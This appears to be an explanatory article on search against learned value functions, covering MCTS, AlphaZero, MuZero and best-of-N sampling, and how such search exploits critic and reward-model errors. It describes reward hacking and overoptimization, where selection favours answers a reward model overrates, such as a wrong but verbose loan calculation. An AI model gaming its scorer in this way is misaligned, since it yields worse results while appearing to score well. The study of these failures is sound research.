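# Search against learned value functions and the exploitation of value errors

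## Planning by search against a learned value estimate

Some AI agents choose actions by looking ahead. They generate possible continuations of the present situation, stop each one after some number of steps, score the resulting situation with a learned function, and take the action that leads towards the best scores. Programs built this way reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by 2017, and researchers have since applied the method to video games, robot control and the step-by-step reasoning of language models. The scoring function is an estimate learned from limited experience, and it is wrong in places. Because the agent acts on whatever scores best, its behaviour depends on where those errors are.

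### The working parts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving feedback. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, such as a position on a chessboard, and an *action* is a move open to it there. After each action the environment (everything outside the agent) passes into a new state and returns a *reward*, a number that grades what has just happened. In chess the reward is zero until the game ends, and then it is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each possible action. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards:

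V_π(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s₀ is the starting state, R(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, T is the last step, and E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. The *value function* V_π gives the total future reward expected from a state if the agent follows policy π. If the only reward is a 1 for eventual success, the value of a state is the chance of success from there. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less.

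Nobody can compute the true value V in any problem of interest, because there are too many continuations to average over. The agent instead learns an approximation, usually a neural network trained to predict the outcomes of past episodes. This approximation is called the *critic*, written V̂, and its *value error* is V̂ − V. A positive error means that the critic's estimate for the state is too high. The true value also depends on who plays from that state onward. A beginner may lose a chess position that a grandmaster would win, so a critic trained on one player's games predicts that player's results.

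An agent with a critic and a way to predict the effects of its actions can plan when it needs to act or beforehand. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe decision-time planning as a computation whose output is one action for the current state. The agent unrolls its predictions from that state, compares the results, acts, and usually discards the estimates. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored value estimate or policy for many states before it meets them, so when it has to act it only looks up the answer.

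*Dream and Search to Control* (Koul, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) combines both styles in a single system. It starts from Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on sequences imagined by a *learned model* (a trained predictor of what follows an action) and acts by sampling from that policy. It adds a lookahead search before each action while the agent is gathering experience. With this search, the agent learned more from the same amount of experience on most of 20 simulated control tasks, but it needed much more computing time.

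Search can help even when the critic can already score the states one move ahead, because a critic often misjudges a position in which something is about to happen. In chess, a network may miss that a queen is about to be captured, but two moves of lookahead reach a position where the queen is gone, which is easy to score. Koul and colleagues remark that with a perfect model and an imperfect value function, deeper lookahead will usually give better behaviour. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that searching at decision time also lets an agent adapt to a situation that its training did not cover, as long as its model is accurate there. Few agents can search all the way to the end, though. According to Alver and Precup, modern decision-time planners usually search part of the way and then rely on stored value estimates.

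### One search, step by step

The most widely used procedure of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced for computer Go. The tree's root is the current state, each branch is an action, and each node is the state that a sequence of actions leads to. A *leaf* is a node where lookahead stops. The classic procedure has four phases, usually called selection, expansion, simulation and backpropagation (*V-VLAPS*, 2026). In the simulation phase, classic programs played on from the leaf, often at random, to see who won. Newer programs replace this with a single call to the critic.

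The version below comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the program MuZero. For every action a at every node s, the search keeps a visit count N(s, a), an average score Q(s, a) and a prior probability P(s, a). It then repeats the following pass, called a simulation, hundreds of times.

**Select.** Starting at the root, the search moves down the tree, and at each node it takes the action with the highest value of

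Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)) · C(s)

where C(s) = c₁ + log[ (N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂ ]

Q(s, a) is the average score that earlier simulations returned after taking action a at s. Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus, which steers the search towards actions it has tried too little. P(s, a) is the *policy prior*, the probability that a trained policy network gives to the action before any search, so the search tends to try moves with a high prior first. N(s) is the total number of visits to all the actions at the node. The bonus has the square root of N(s) in its numerator and the action's own count, N(s, a), in its denominator, so it falls as the search tries that action and rises slowly as the search tries others. C(s) sets the weight of the bonus relative to Q. With MuZero's constants, c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652, it starts at about 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after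 800 visits, so it is nearly constant in searches of ordinary length.

The expansion step begins when the search reaches an action it has not yet tried. The search computes the resulting state and adds it to the tree as a new node, and the policy network supplies prior probabilities for the actions available from that state.

**Evaluate.** The critic scores the new node. This number, V̂(leaf), stands in for everything that would happen afterwards.

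**Back up.** The search passes the score back along the path to the root. For each action on the path it forms a return G, which is the sum of the rewards collected between that point and the leaf, plus the critic's score for the leaf, with discounting where the problem calls for it. It then folds G into the running average:

new Q = (N · Q + G) / (N + 1)

and raises the visit count by one. In a two-player game it also switches sides at every level, since a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

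A single output of the critic can change which action the search tries next. Suppose a one-player problem has scores between 0 and 1 and no rewards along the way, and the search has passed through a node 16 times. Action A has a prior of 0.8, 15 visits and an average of 0.50. Action B has a prior of 0.2, one visit and an average of 0.40. The bonus is 0.25 for A and 0.50 for B, so the totals are 0.75 and 0.90, and the next simulation goes down B despite its lower average. If the critic scores the new leaf there at 0.20, B's average drops to 0.30 and its total to 0.64, and the search returns to A. If the critic instead scores the leaf at 0.90, B's average rises to 0.65 and its total to 0.99, and the following simulation goes down B again.

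When the simulations run out, the agent chooses an action using the visit counts at the root. It may take the most visited action, or it may sample, giving each action a probability proportional to N(a)^(1/T), where N(a) is the action's visit count and the temperature T controls how strongly the choice favours the most visited action. If two actions have 600 and 200 visits, the agent picks the first with probability 75 per cent at T = 1 and almost 99 per cent at T = 0.25. The agent then carries out the chosen action outside the simulation, observes the new state and starts searching again.

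### AlphaZero, MuZero and language-model search

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program built at the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero has the exact rules of the game and uses them to generate every position in the tree, list the legal moves and detect the end of the game. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the backup uses the real result instead of the critic's estimate. For unfinished positions, a single neural network outputs both the move probabilities, which serve as the prior, and the value, an estimate of the expected final result. The network learned both from games the program played against itself, using 800 simulations for each move. The network's quality mattered a great deal because AlphaZero examined only about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish,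 the leading conventional program, examined 70 million. AlphaZero still lost none of their 100 games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

MuZero runs nearly the same search as AlphaZero, but without the rules. One network turns the observations so far into an internal state. A second takes an internal state and an action and predicts the next internal state and the reward, and a third outputs a prior and a value for any internal state. The internal states need not resemble real board positions or screens, because the networks are trained only to predict reward, value and policy. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root, where it can query the environment. It does not treat the end of a game specially, so simulations can run past it, and the backup always uses the network's own score. Every prior, reward and value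 in a MuZero search therefore comes from a trained network, and the path to each leaf is also a prediction, whereas AlphaZero's averages include some certain results.

In language-model search, the state is the text so far (the question and any reasoning the model has written), and an action adds the next piece. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) treat the piece as a sentence in some tasks and as a token (a word or fragment of a word) in others. The search needs no learned model of the environment because adding a sentence to a text has exactly one result, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*. The language model supplies the prior. It cannot list every possible next sentence, so the search samples a handful and chooses among those,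 which limits what it can find. On Game24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers, Feng and colleagues raised the number of candidates per step from 6 to 50. The success rate of their AlphaZero-style search rose from about 42 to 75 per cent, but the search generated more than twice as much text.

Language-model search uses a wider variety of critics than game search does. Feng and colleagues trained a value network for partial answers and an outcome reward model for complete ones, because at test time there is often no rule for checking whether an answer is right. Several other systems in the survey by Wei and colleagues use a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores the intermediate steps of the reasoning, either alone or in combination with other scores. A PRM is a slightly imperfect substitute for a critic, because a step can be valid without bringing the solution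 closer to a correct answer. Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish the quality of a single step from the value of a partial solution, meaning its potential to end in a correct answer. The simplest method, *best-of-N* sampling, uses no tree. The language model writes N complete answers, and the system keeps the one that a reward model scores highest.

### Where the critic's output becomes the thing maximized

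Tree search maximizes in the select step, where it takes the action with the highest Q plus bonus. The critic's output enters Q through the backup. MuZero's board games have no discount and no rewards before the end, so the return G is the critic's score for the leaf, and Q(s, a) is a plain average of V̂ over the leaves that the search has reached through action a. An action's bonus shrinks as its visits accumulate. At the root after 800 simulations, a move with a prior of 0.5 and 600 visits has a bonus of about 0.03, so Q mostly determines which action is selected. Visits therefore concentrate on actions with high Q, and the final choice by visit count favors the same actions.

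Simpler procedures maximize the estimated value explicitly. Schrittwieser and colleagues mention that a naive search could pick the sequence of actions "that maximizes the value function", meaning the learned one. Wei and colleagues write test-time search for language models as p* = argmax V(p), where p is a chain of reasoning and V is whatever evaluator the system has. Neither method uses the true value. Evidence of it comes only after the agent has acted, when the game is won or lost or somebody checks the answer. Further training may then correct the evaluator.

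V̂ is the true value plus the value error, so an option can rank highest because its prospects are good or because the critic overrates it, and the search cannot directly distinguish the two. Selecting options because the critic overrates them is called the *exploitation of value errors*, a term that applies with or without intent. How strong is the effect, and does more search reduce it or make it worse?

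It also raises the question of whether an agent that searches against V̂ is pursuing the score or the outcomes the score is meant to forecast. The formulas above seem to describe *critic-score maximization*, which means choosing whatever gets the highest score from the critic, even where that score wrongly predicts the outcome. But the designers trained the critic to forecast wins and correct answers, and a chess player who relies on fallible judgement is still trying to win the game.

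## Why the highest-scored option is usually overrated

When an agent takes the option with the highest estimated value, that option is usually worth less than the estimate. Noise in the critic's scores is enough to cause this, even if the critic has no general tendency to overrate options. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a study of decision analysis, where practitioners rank alternatives by estimates such as expected net present value.

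The proof is short. Suppose an agent compares N options with true values V₁, …, V_N. The critic gives option i the score V̂ᵢ = Vᵢ + Xᵢ, where the value error Xᵢ averages zero for every option. Call the option with the highest score w, for winner, and the option with the highest true value b, for best. The winner's score is at least as high as b's score, whatever the errors turn out to be. Averaged over the errors, b's score equals b's true value, so the winner's average score is at least V_b. And since no option is worth more than b, the winner's average true value is at most V_b:

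E[V̂_w] ≥ V_b ≥ E[V_w]

The expected *disappointment*, E[V̂_w − V_w], is the average amount by which the estimated value of the highest-scored option w exceeds its true value. It is zero only if the best option gets the highest score every time.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with three options that are all worth exactly zero. The scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, so an agent that trusts the score expects 0.85 on average and receives zero. Its choice was not a mistake, since the other two options were also worth zero. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will bring, and says the decision itself need not be bad.

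*Harm*, unlike disappointment, means that searching further lowers the true value of the chosen option, compared with a shorter search or a random pick. The two can move in opposite directions. *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results for three options evenly spaced in true value. When the spacing equals one standard deviation of the error, the agent picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 given in the original paper. At a spacing of two standard deviations, the agent picks the best option 92 per cent of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.21. Disappointment is greatest when the options are equally good, in which case the choice does not affect the true value obtained.

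Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item. The overestimate costs the winner money directly, because the winner pays the bid. An inflated score harms an agent only when a later decision depends on the score's level, for instance when the agent compares the highest-scored option with one it has evaluated more carefully, or when a search tree passes the inflated score up to an earlier choice.

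### How the overrating grows with more options

To see how both quantities change with the size of the search, let the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the errors be independent of them with the same distribution. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Let m_N be the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner's expected score is then 1.41 times m_N. Half of the variance in the scores comes from true values and half from errors, so on average half of any score is real:

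E[V | V̂ = s] = s/2

| Options compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

Increasing the number of options from 10 to 1,000 raises the overestimate of the highest-scored option from 1.1 to 2.3, but that option's true value also keeps rising, so the larger overestimate does no harm. Later gains take more computation. Going from 100 options to 1,000 adds about 0.5 to the true value and takes ten times as much computation.

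The same pattern holds for a much worse critic. If its errors have a standard deviation of 3, an option's true value is on average only a tenth of its score. The highest-scored of 100 options then has an average score of 7.9 and an average true value of 0.8. An agent that trusted the score would greatly overestimate the option's value, but it would still do better than by picking at random.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they describe as disciplined skepticism. The correction pulls each score towards the value expected before seeing it, and pulls harder when the score is noisier. In the table's example it halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking, and so the agent's choice, unchanged. The ranking changes only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 3.0 with an error standard deviation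 of 1, and option B scores 2.5 with an error standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected values are 1.5 and 2.0, so B becomes the better choice.

The right amount of correction depends on how much the options differ. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compared several ways of estimating the value of the winning treatment in a randomized experiment, and no method was best in every case. The winner's uncorrected estimate did best when the treatments differed widely, while cross-fitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the data and estimates its value on another, did best when the treatments were similar. This fits Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, in which disappointment nearly vanishes once the options are far apart.

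A learned critic may already contain some of this correction. A network trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average outcome among situations that look alike to it, and averaging already pulls its predictions in from the extremes. If the critic were perfectly calibrated, meaning that situations it scores at s are worth s on average, the winner among options drawn from the same population would not be overrated on average. But real critics learn from limited data and are calibrated at best over the kinds of situation that appeared in training. A search keeps whatever scores highest, so it does not sample those situations evenly.

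### When a longer search makes the choice worse

Whether more search helps depends on the true value of the options with very high scores. In the example with normal distributions, a higher score always means a higher true value on average, so the only reason to stop searching early is to save compute. More search can improve the choice at first and later make it worse only if this relation weakens or reverses at the highest scores.

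This can happen because of the size of the rarest errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while wealth and earthquake size are common examples of heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses a score U that is the sum of true utility V and an independent error X. It examines how the average V among options with U above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold is similar to searching over more options, since the winner then needs a higher score.

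If the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal distribution's does, and true utility has no upper limit, the average utility of the selected options grows without bound as selection gets stricter. If the error is heavy-tailed and true utility has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average utility falls back to what it was with no selection, because a very high score is almost always due to the error. Suppose true utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an option scores 50. A utility of 25 plus an error of 25 would require a utility 25 standard deviations above average, which in practice never occurs. An error close to 50 with an ordinary utility is rare but far more likely. The score therefore carries almost no information about the option's utility. This outcome has been called "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being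 a good measure once it becomes a target.

The theorem does not show how common the problem is, so Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The small model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on the chat model's texts looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. The evidence about errors is indirect because the experiment measured the total score, but light tails in the total make heavy tails in the error unlikely.

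A critic with a limited output range cannot have heavy-tailed errors. If it gives a probability of winning, for example, it is never wrong by more than 1. But bounded errors can still lead to bad choices if they are concentrated in unusual options. Suppose true values are again normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the critic scores 999 in 1,000 options perfectly. It overrates the remaining one in 1,000 by 10 points, though these odd options are, on average, no better or worse than the others. The winner's expected true value is 1.5 with 10 options, 2.3 with 100, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.9 with 3,000. It falls in larger batches because an odd option wins whenever one is present, and the chance that a batch contains at least one rises from about 10 per cent with 100 options to 95 per cent with 3,000.

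This critic is good by the usual measure of accuracy, with a mean squared error of 0.1 compared with 1.0 for the noisy critic in the table above. Yet the option that the noisy critic scores highest among 3,000 is worth about 2.5. A low average error on typical situations is a poor guide to what a long search will find, because the search returns the options where the error is largest.

If the errors are independent of true value, the highest-scored option is on average at least as good as a random pick, because a more valuable option always has a better chance of getting the highest score than a less valuable one. It can be worse than a random pick on average only if the errors favour bad options, for example when a reward model gives higher scores to long, confident answers on questions where such answers tend to be wrong. Kwa and colleagues, whose results on selection assume independence,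 note that it seems not to hold in practice.

### Best-of-N and its turning point

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest search to study because it has a single level and N alone sets how hard the system searches. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the name overoptimization to the decline in true performance that can follow when a system optimizes an imperfect score further. Later work on best-of-N has largely built on theirs.

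One can calculate exactly how far best-of-N moves the answers away from what the language model would normally write. Rank all the model's possible answers by score and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer has a uniformly distributed u. The highest of N has density N·u^(N−1), which concentrates near 1 as N grows. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, is the average of the logarithm of this density over the winning answers:

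KL = ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u] = ln N − (N − 1)/N

The last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/N for the winner. The divergence is 1.4 at N = 10, 3.6 at N = 100 and 5.2 at N = 512. As long as no two answers tie, it depends on N and not on the quality of the reward model. The density never exceeds N, so best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely as before. If the language model produces a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 returns it at most 1 per cent of the time.

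A small divergence from the base model does not always give such protection. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the score is heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence at once. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. Best-of-N with a modest N cannot do this, because it only chooses among N samples from the base model.

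The main theorem of *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) is that, as N grows, the average true reward rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The theorem assumes that the true reward is bounded and that a larger N always shifts probability towards answers with higher scores, in a precise sense that best-of-N satisfies. If the curve of true reward against score percentile is smooth, its slopes at the two ends determine which pattern occurs. For example, average true reward rises and then falls with N if true reward increases with score among the lowest-scored answers and decreases with score among the highest-scored ones.

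A toy case from the same paper has a closed formula. The true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an answer's score percentile written as a fraction, so it peaks at about the 92nd percentile and drops to zero at the top. If the reward is scaled so that the best possible answer gets 1, a random answer averages 0.19. As best-of-n chooses from more answers, the score of the chosen answer keeps rising, but its average reward peaks at 0.68, with n = 12 and n = 13 tied, then falls to 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000, far below a random pick.

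The theorem is too strong as stated. The critic from the previous section overrates one option in 1,000 by 10 points. With that critic, the winner's true value rises to 2.3 at 100 options and falls to 0.9 at 3,000, but it rises again to 1.5 at 10,000, because a batch of that size contains about ten overrated options and the search picks the best of them. Cutting off true values beyond ±5 satisfies the theorem's boundedness condition and barely changes these figures, so there are two turning points where the theorem allows one. The proof wrongly applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N. The conclusion holds if true reward rises and then falls only once as the score percentile increases, as in the toy case.

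Khalaf and colleagues use the single turning point to choose N. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, starts from a calibration set of answers with both a reward-model score and a true reward. It converts the scores to percentiles and looks for the n at which the average true reward stops changing:

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

Here r(u) is the true reward of answers at percentile u. The factor 1 + n ln u is negative for percentiles below e^(−1/n) and positive above it, because a slightly larger n shifts probability from lower-scored answers to higher-scored ones. At n = 12, the dividing line is at the 92nd percentile. Increasing n stops helping when the true reward gained above the line equals the true reward lost below it. The algorithm finds this value of n with a standard root-finding method and rounds it to a whole number. If the curve has a second turning point, the algorithm may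 find the wrong root.

The method can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which draws n answers and returns answer i with probability proportional to e^(λ·scoreᵢ). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and reversed the relation between score and true quality among the top summaries. Even when they reversed it for only the top 5 per cent, soft selection with a tuned λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from roughly n = 50 upwards.

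A second experiment used errors that arose in training. The researchers treated a larger reward model's scores as the true reward and trained small reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, in some runs with noise in a quarter of the labels. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When the true reward rose and then fell as n or λ increased, tuning n or λ kept it at or near its peak. When the small model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the small model's score. Tuning requires a calibration set with true rewards, and if a stronger reward model supplies them, its errors affect the choice of n.

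### Measurements on reasoning problems

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the rise and fall on questions with checkable answers, so they did not need another reward model to judge correctness. They tested Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on three benchmarks: GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems from Cobbe and colleagues' *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021); MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems; and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, mostly outside mathematics. For each question, they ran best-of-N with N between 1 and 512 and checked whether the chosen answer was correct.

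The scores came from a small, general-purpose reward model from the OpenAssistant project, trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies, with no special training in checking mathematics. Yu and colleagues chose it because it did better on GSM8K than two other reward models of similar size. All three showed the same rise and fall. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512, in per cent.

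| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Uncertainty penalty alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

With the reward model alone, accuracy at 512 answers was lower than at the best N on every benchmark. This is harm in the sense used here, since the system did more work and returned worse answers. Accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points on GSM8K and almost to zero on BIG-Bench Hard. Errors unrelated to correctness could lower accuracy only to that of a single random answer. So unless the language model got fewer than 2 per cent of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks right on a single attempt, the reward model was favouring wrong answers.

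The remedy in the table is an *uncertainty penalty*, which Yu and colleagues call "caution". It lowers the score of answers unlike the ones the language model usually gives. The first ten layers of the reward model turn each answer into a list of numbers. Before any selection takes place, the researchers train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers, using the language model's ordinary answers to GSM8K training questions. This step needs no information about which answers are correct. The second network predicts well on answers like those it has seen and badly on strange ones, so the size of its prediction error shows how unfamiliar an answer is. The system then ranks the answers by

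adjusted score = reward-model score − λ · prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is one form of pessimism, the more general strategy of marking down options whose value is uncertain.

Adding the penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy then improved steadily with N, although in their table it fell 1.5 points from its peak. Results on GSM8K were best when the penalty had a weight of 0.6 to 0.8 in the combined score. The standard form of the technique, in which the second network imitates a third one with random weights, barely helped. At a weight of 0.8, it ended at 74.9 per cent with 512 answers, against 81.0 for the version based on the reward model's own layers. A predictor that was too good also did slightly worse, apparently because it learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers as well.

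In the penalty-only column, the system ignores the reward model's score and returns the most typical-looking answer, yet it beats selection by the reward model on all three benchmarks. On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard it also beats the combination, so adding the reward model's score made the results worse there. These results come from one weak scorer and one small language model, and a scorer trained to check mathematics might remain reliable up to a much larger N.

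The penalty also succeeds partly because of format. The GSM8K prompt asked for the final number in a fixed form at the end. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that on easy problems, where most answers contain the right number, the penalty alone helps at least by filtering out answers in the wrong form. The reward model's scores depended little on form and tended to be higher for long explanations with many visible steps, whether or not they were right. One question asked how much a borrower owes after three months on a $100 loan at 2 per cent interest a month. The reward model gave a high score to an answer that treated the rate as annual, made an arithmetic slip and arrived at $105. It gave a low score to an answer with the correct figure, $106, which the penalty scored well.

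Yu and colleagues also analyse their method in a mathematical model where answers are points in space, scores and true rewards are linear functions, and the reward model's errors lie entirely in directions unrelated to quality. Ordinary best-of-N then achieves a fixed fraction of the best reward available, while the loss from a well-chosen penalty stays below a limit that does not depend on N, so the penalty gives a higher true reward once N is large enough. This setting is essentially the normal-distribution example from earlier in this section, where the true reward of the best-of-N answer keeps rising with N, though more slowly than it could. The analysis therefore explains why a penalty can beat plain selection, but not the decline that the experiments measured, which requires errors concentrated among the highest-scoring answers.

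## How search trees correct value errors and how they amplify them

Value errors affect a search tree differently than best-of-N because the tree has many levels. The search uses the critic to score later situations and combines many of these scores into one estimate for each available action. To isolate the effect of the critic's errors, we can assume that the search has the exact rules, as AlphaZero does.

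### What looking further ahead guarantees

Suppose the critic's score for any state is within ε of the state's true value, meaning its value under the best possible play. For every sequence of h actions, the agent adds up the exact discounted rewards along the way, then adds γ^h times the critic's score for the final state. Only this last term contains the critic's error, so the agent's estimate for any sequence is off by at most γ^h · ε.

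In the worst case the critic underrates the best sequence by that amount and overrates a rival by the same amount, and the agent gives up 2γ^h · ε at a single decision. It may do so again at every later decision. A loss t steps later counts only γ^t as much, and 1 + γ + γ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so

loss ≤ 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ)

The loss is the value of the current state under best play minus the value the agent actually obtains. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), a paper on planning for control tasks, gives an upper bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) on this loss for one step of lookahead.

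With γ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 3.8 for one step of lookahead and 2.4 for ten. If each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, the total discounted reward is at most 20, so going from one step to ten reduces the bound from 19 to 12 per cent of that maximum. About 14 more steps would halve the bound, but even with only two actions per step, they would make the full tree about 16,000 times as large.

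*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a more general bound, with separate terms for errors in a learned model, incomplete search and value error. If the model is exact and the search complete, only the value term, 2γ^h ε / (1 − γ^h), remains. In the example this is 0.3 for ten steps, one eighth of the earlier figure. The denominator is larger because the bound includes one loss for every h steps, which fits an agent that carries out all h planned actions before it searches again.

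AlphaZero and most other planners search again after every action, so the weaker bound applies to them. Searching again usually helps, but it can also lead the agent to delay indefinitely. Suppose a route to a distant reward is open at every step, and the critic's errors always make setting out one step later look slightly better. An agent that replans at every step never sets out, even though following its first plan would have delayed it by only one step.

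Neither bound guarantees that the agent does better with search than without it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), drawing on work by the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas, distinguishes rollout from lookahead with an arbitrary value estimate. In a rollout, the leaf scores are the true values of some fixed policy, which the search can obtain by playing on from the leaf with that policy. The resulting agent is at least as good as the fixed policy in every state. Lookahead from an arbitrary estimate, such as a learned critic, has no such guarantee.

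### Games without discounting

Chess and Go programs do not discount future rewards, so γ = 1. Then γ^h is 1 at every depth h and the denominator 1 − γ is zero, which makes the bound infinite. Discounting therefore cannot explain AlphaZero's success in Go, although the survey attributes the program's success to each level of search shrinking the critic's error by a factor of γ.

For tasks of a fixed length H without discounting, *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a bound of (2H/h) · ε on the reward lost when searching h steps ahead, where ε is the largest error that each update of the stored values can add. In a board game where each player makes 100 moves and a win counts +1 and a loss −1, ε = 0.1 gives a bound of 20/h. The best and worst outcomes differ by only 2, so the bound is informative only if the search looks more than ten of the player's own moves ahead, or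 about 20 moves counting the opponent's.

These formulas leave out why search helps in such games. The tree can reach finished positions, where the value error is zero. A search with a maximum backup that follows every line to the end of the game plays perfectly even if the critic outputs random numbers. A search that stops earlier helps if the critic judges the leaf positions more accurately than the current one, as in the earlier example of the queen about to be captured.

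KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has analysed openings on a 9×9 board at great depth, and its developer publishes the results as tables. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that after further search, most openings previously rated as draws kept that rating, while the estimated chances of winning after many inferior moves shifted closer to 0 or 100 per cent. Some estimates changed by much more, which means that the earlier search had propagated a serious misjudgement.

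There is strong practical evidence for search on full-sized problems. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the large gap between AlphaZero with search and its trained network alone to long lookahead, which corrects for the network's imperfections. The backgammon program TD-Gammon also played much better when it used rollouts. According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 points of Elo, the usual rating scale for such games. A player with a lead of that size wins 70 to 81 per cent of games.

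### Maximum and average backups

The backup determines how the critic's errors affect the root. Suppose a position has four possible moves, each leading to a position with a true value of 0, and the critic scores each of them +1 or −1 at random. A *maximum backup* gives the position the highest of the four scores, which is +1 unless all four are −1. That happens one time in 16, so the backed-up score averages 15/16 − 1/16 = 0.875. An *average backup* gives the mean of the four scores, which is 0 on average. The maximum backup's bias is the optimizer's curse again, but here the inflated score also affects an earlier choice.

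Suppose action A leads to this position and action B leads to one truly worth 0.5, which the critic scores correctly. With a maximum backup, the agent takes A 15 times in 16 and gets an average true value of 0.03, although B would give 0.5. With an average backup, A's score exceeds 0.5 only one time in 16 and equals it four times in 16.

In a two-player game, *minimax* search takes the maximum where the agent moves and the minimum where the opponent moves. The upward bias from the maximum and the downward bias from the minimum do not cancel. The table continues the example in which every position is truly worth 0 and has four moves, and the critic scores each leaf +1 or −1 at random.

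| Moves searched | Who moves last | Average score at the root, minimax | Average score at the root, averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent | 0.88 | 0 |
| 2 | Opponent | −0.54 | 0 |
| 3 | Agent | 0.99 | 0 |
| 4 | Opponent | −0.98 | 0 |

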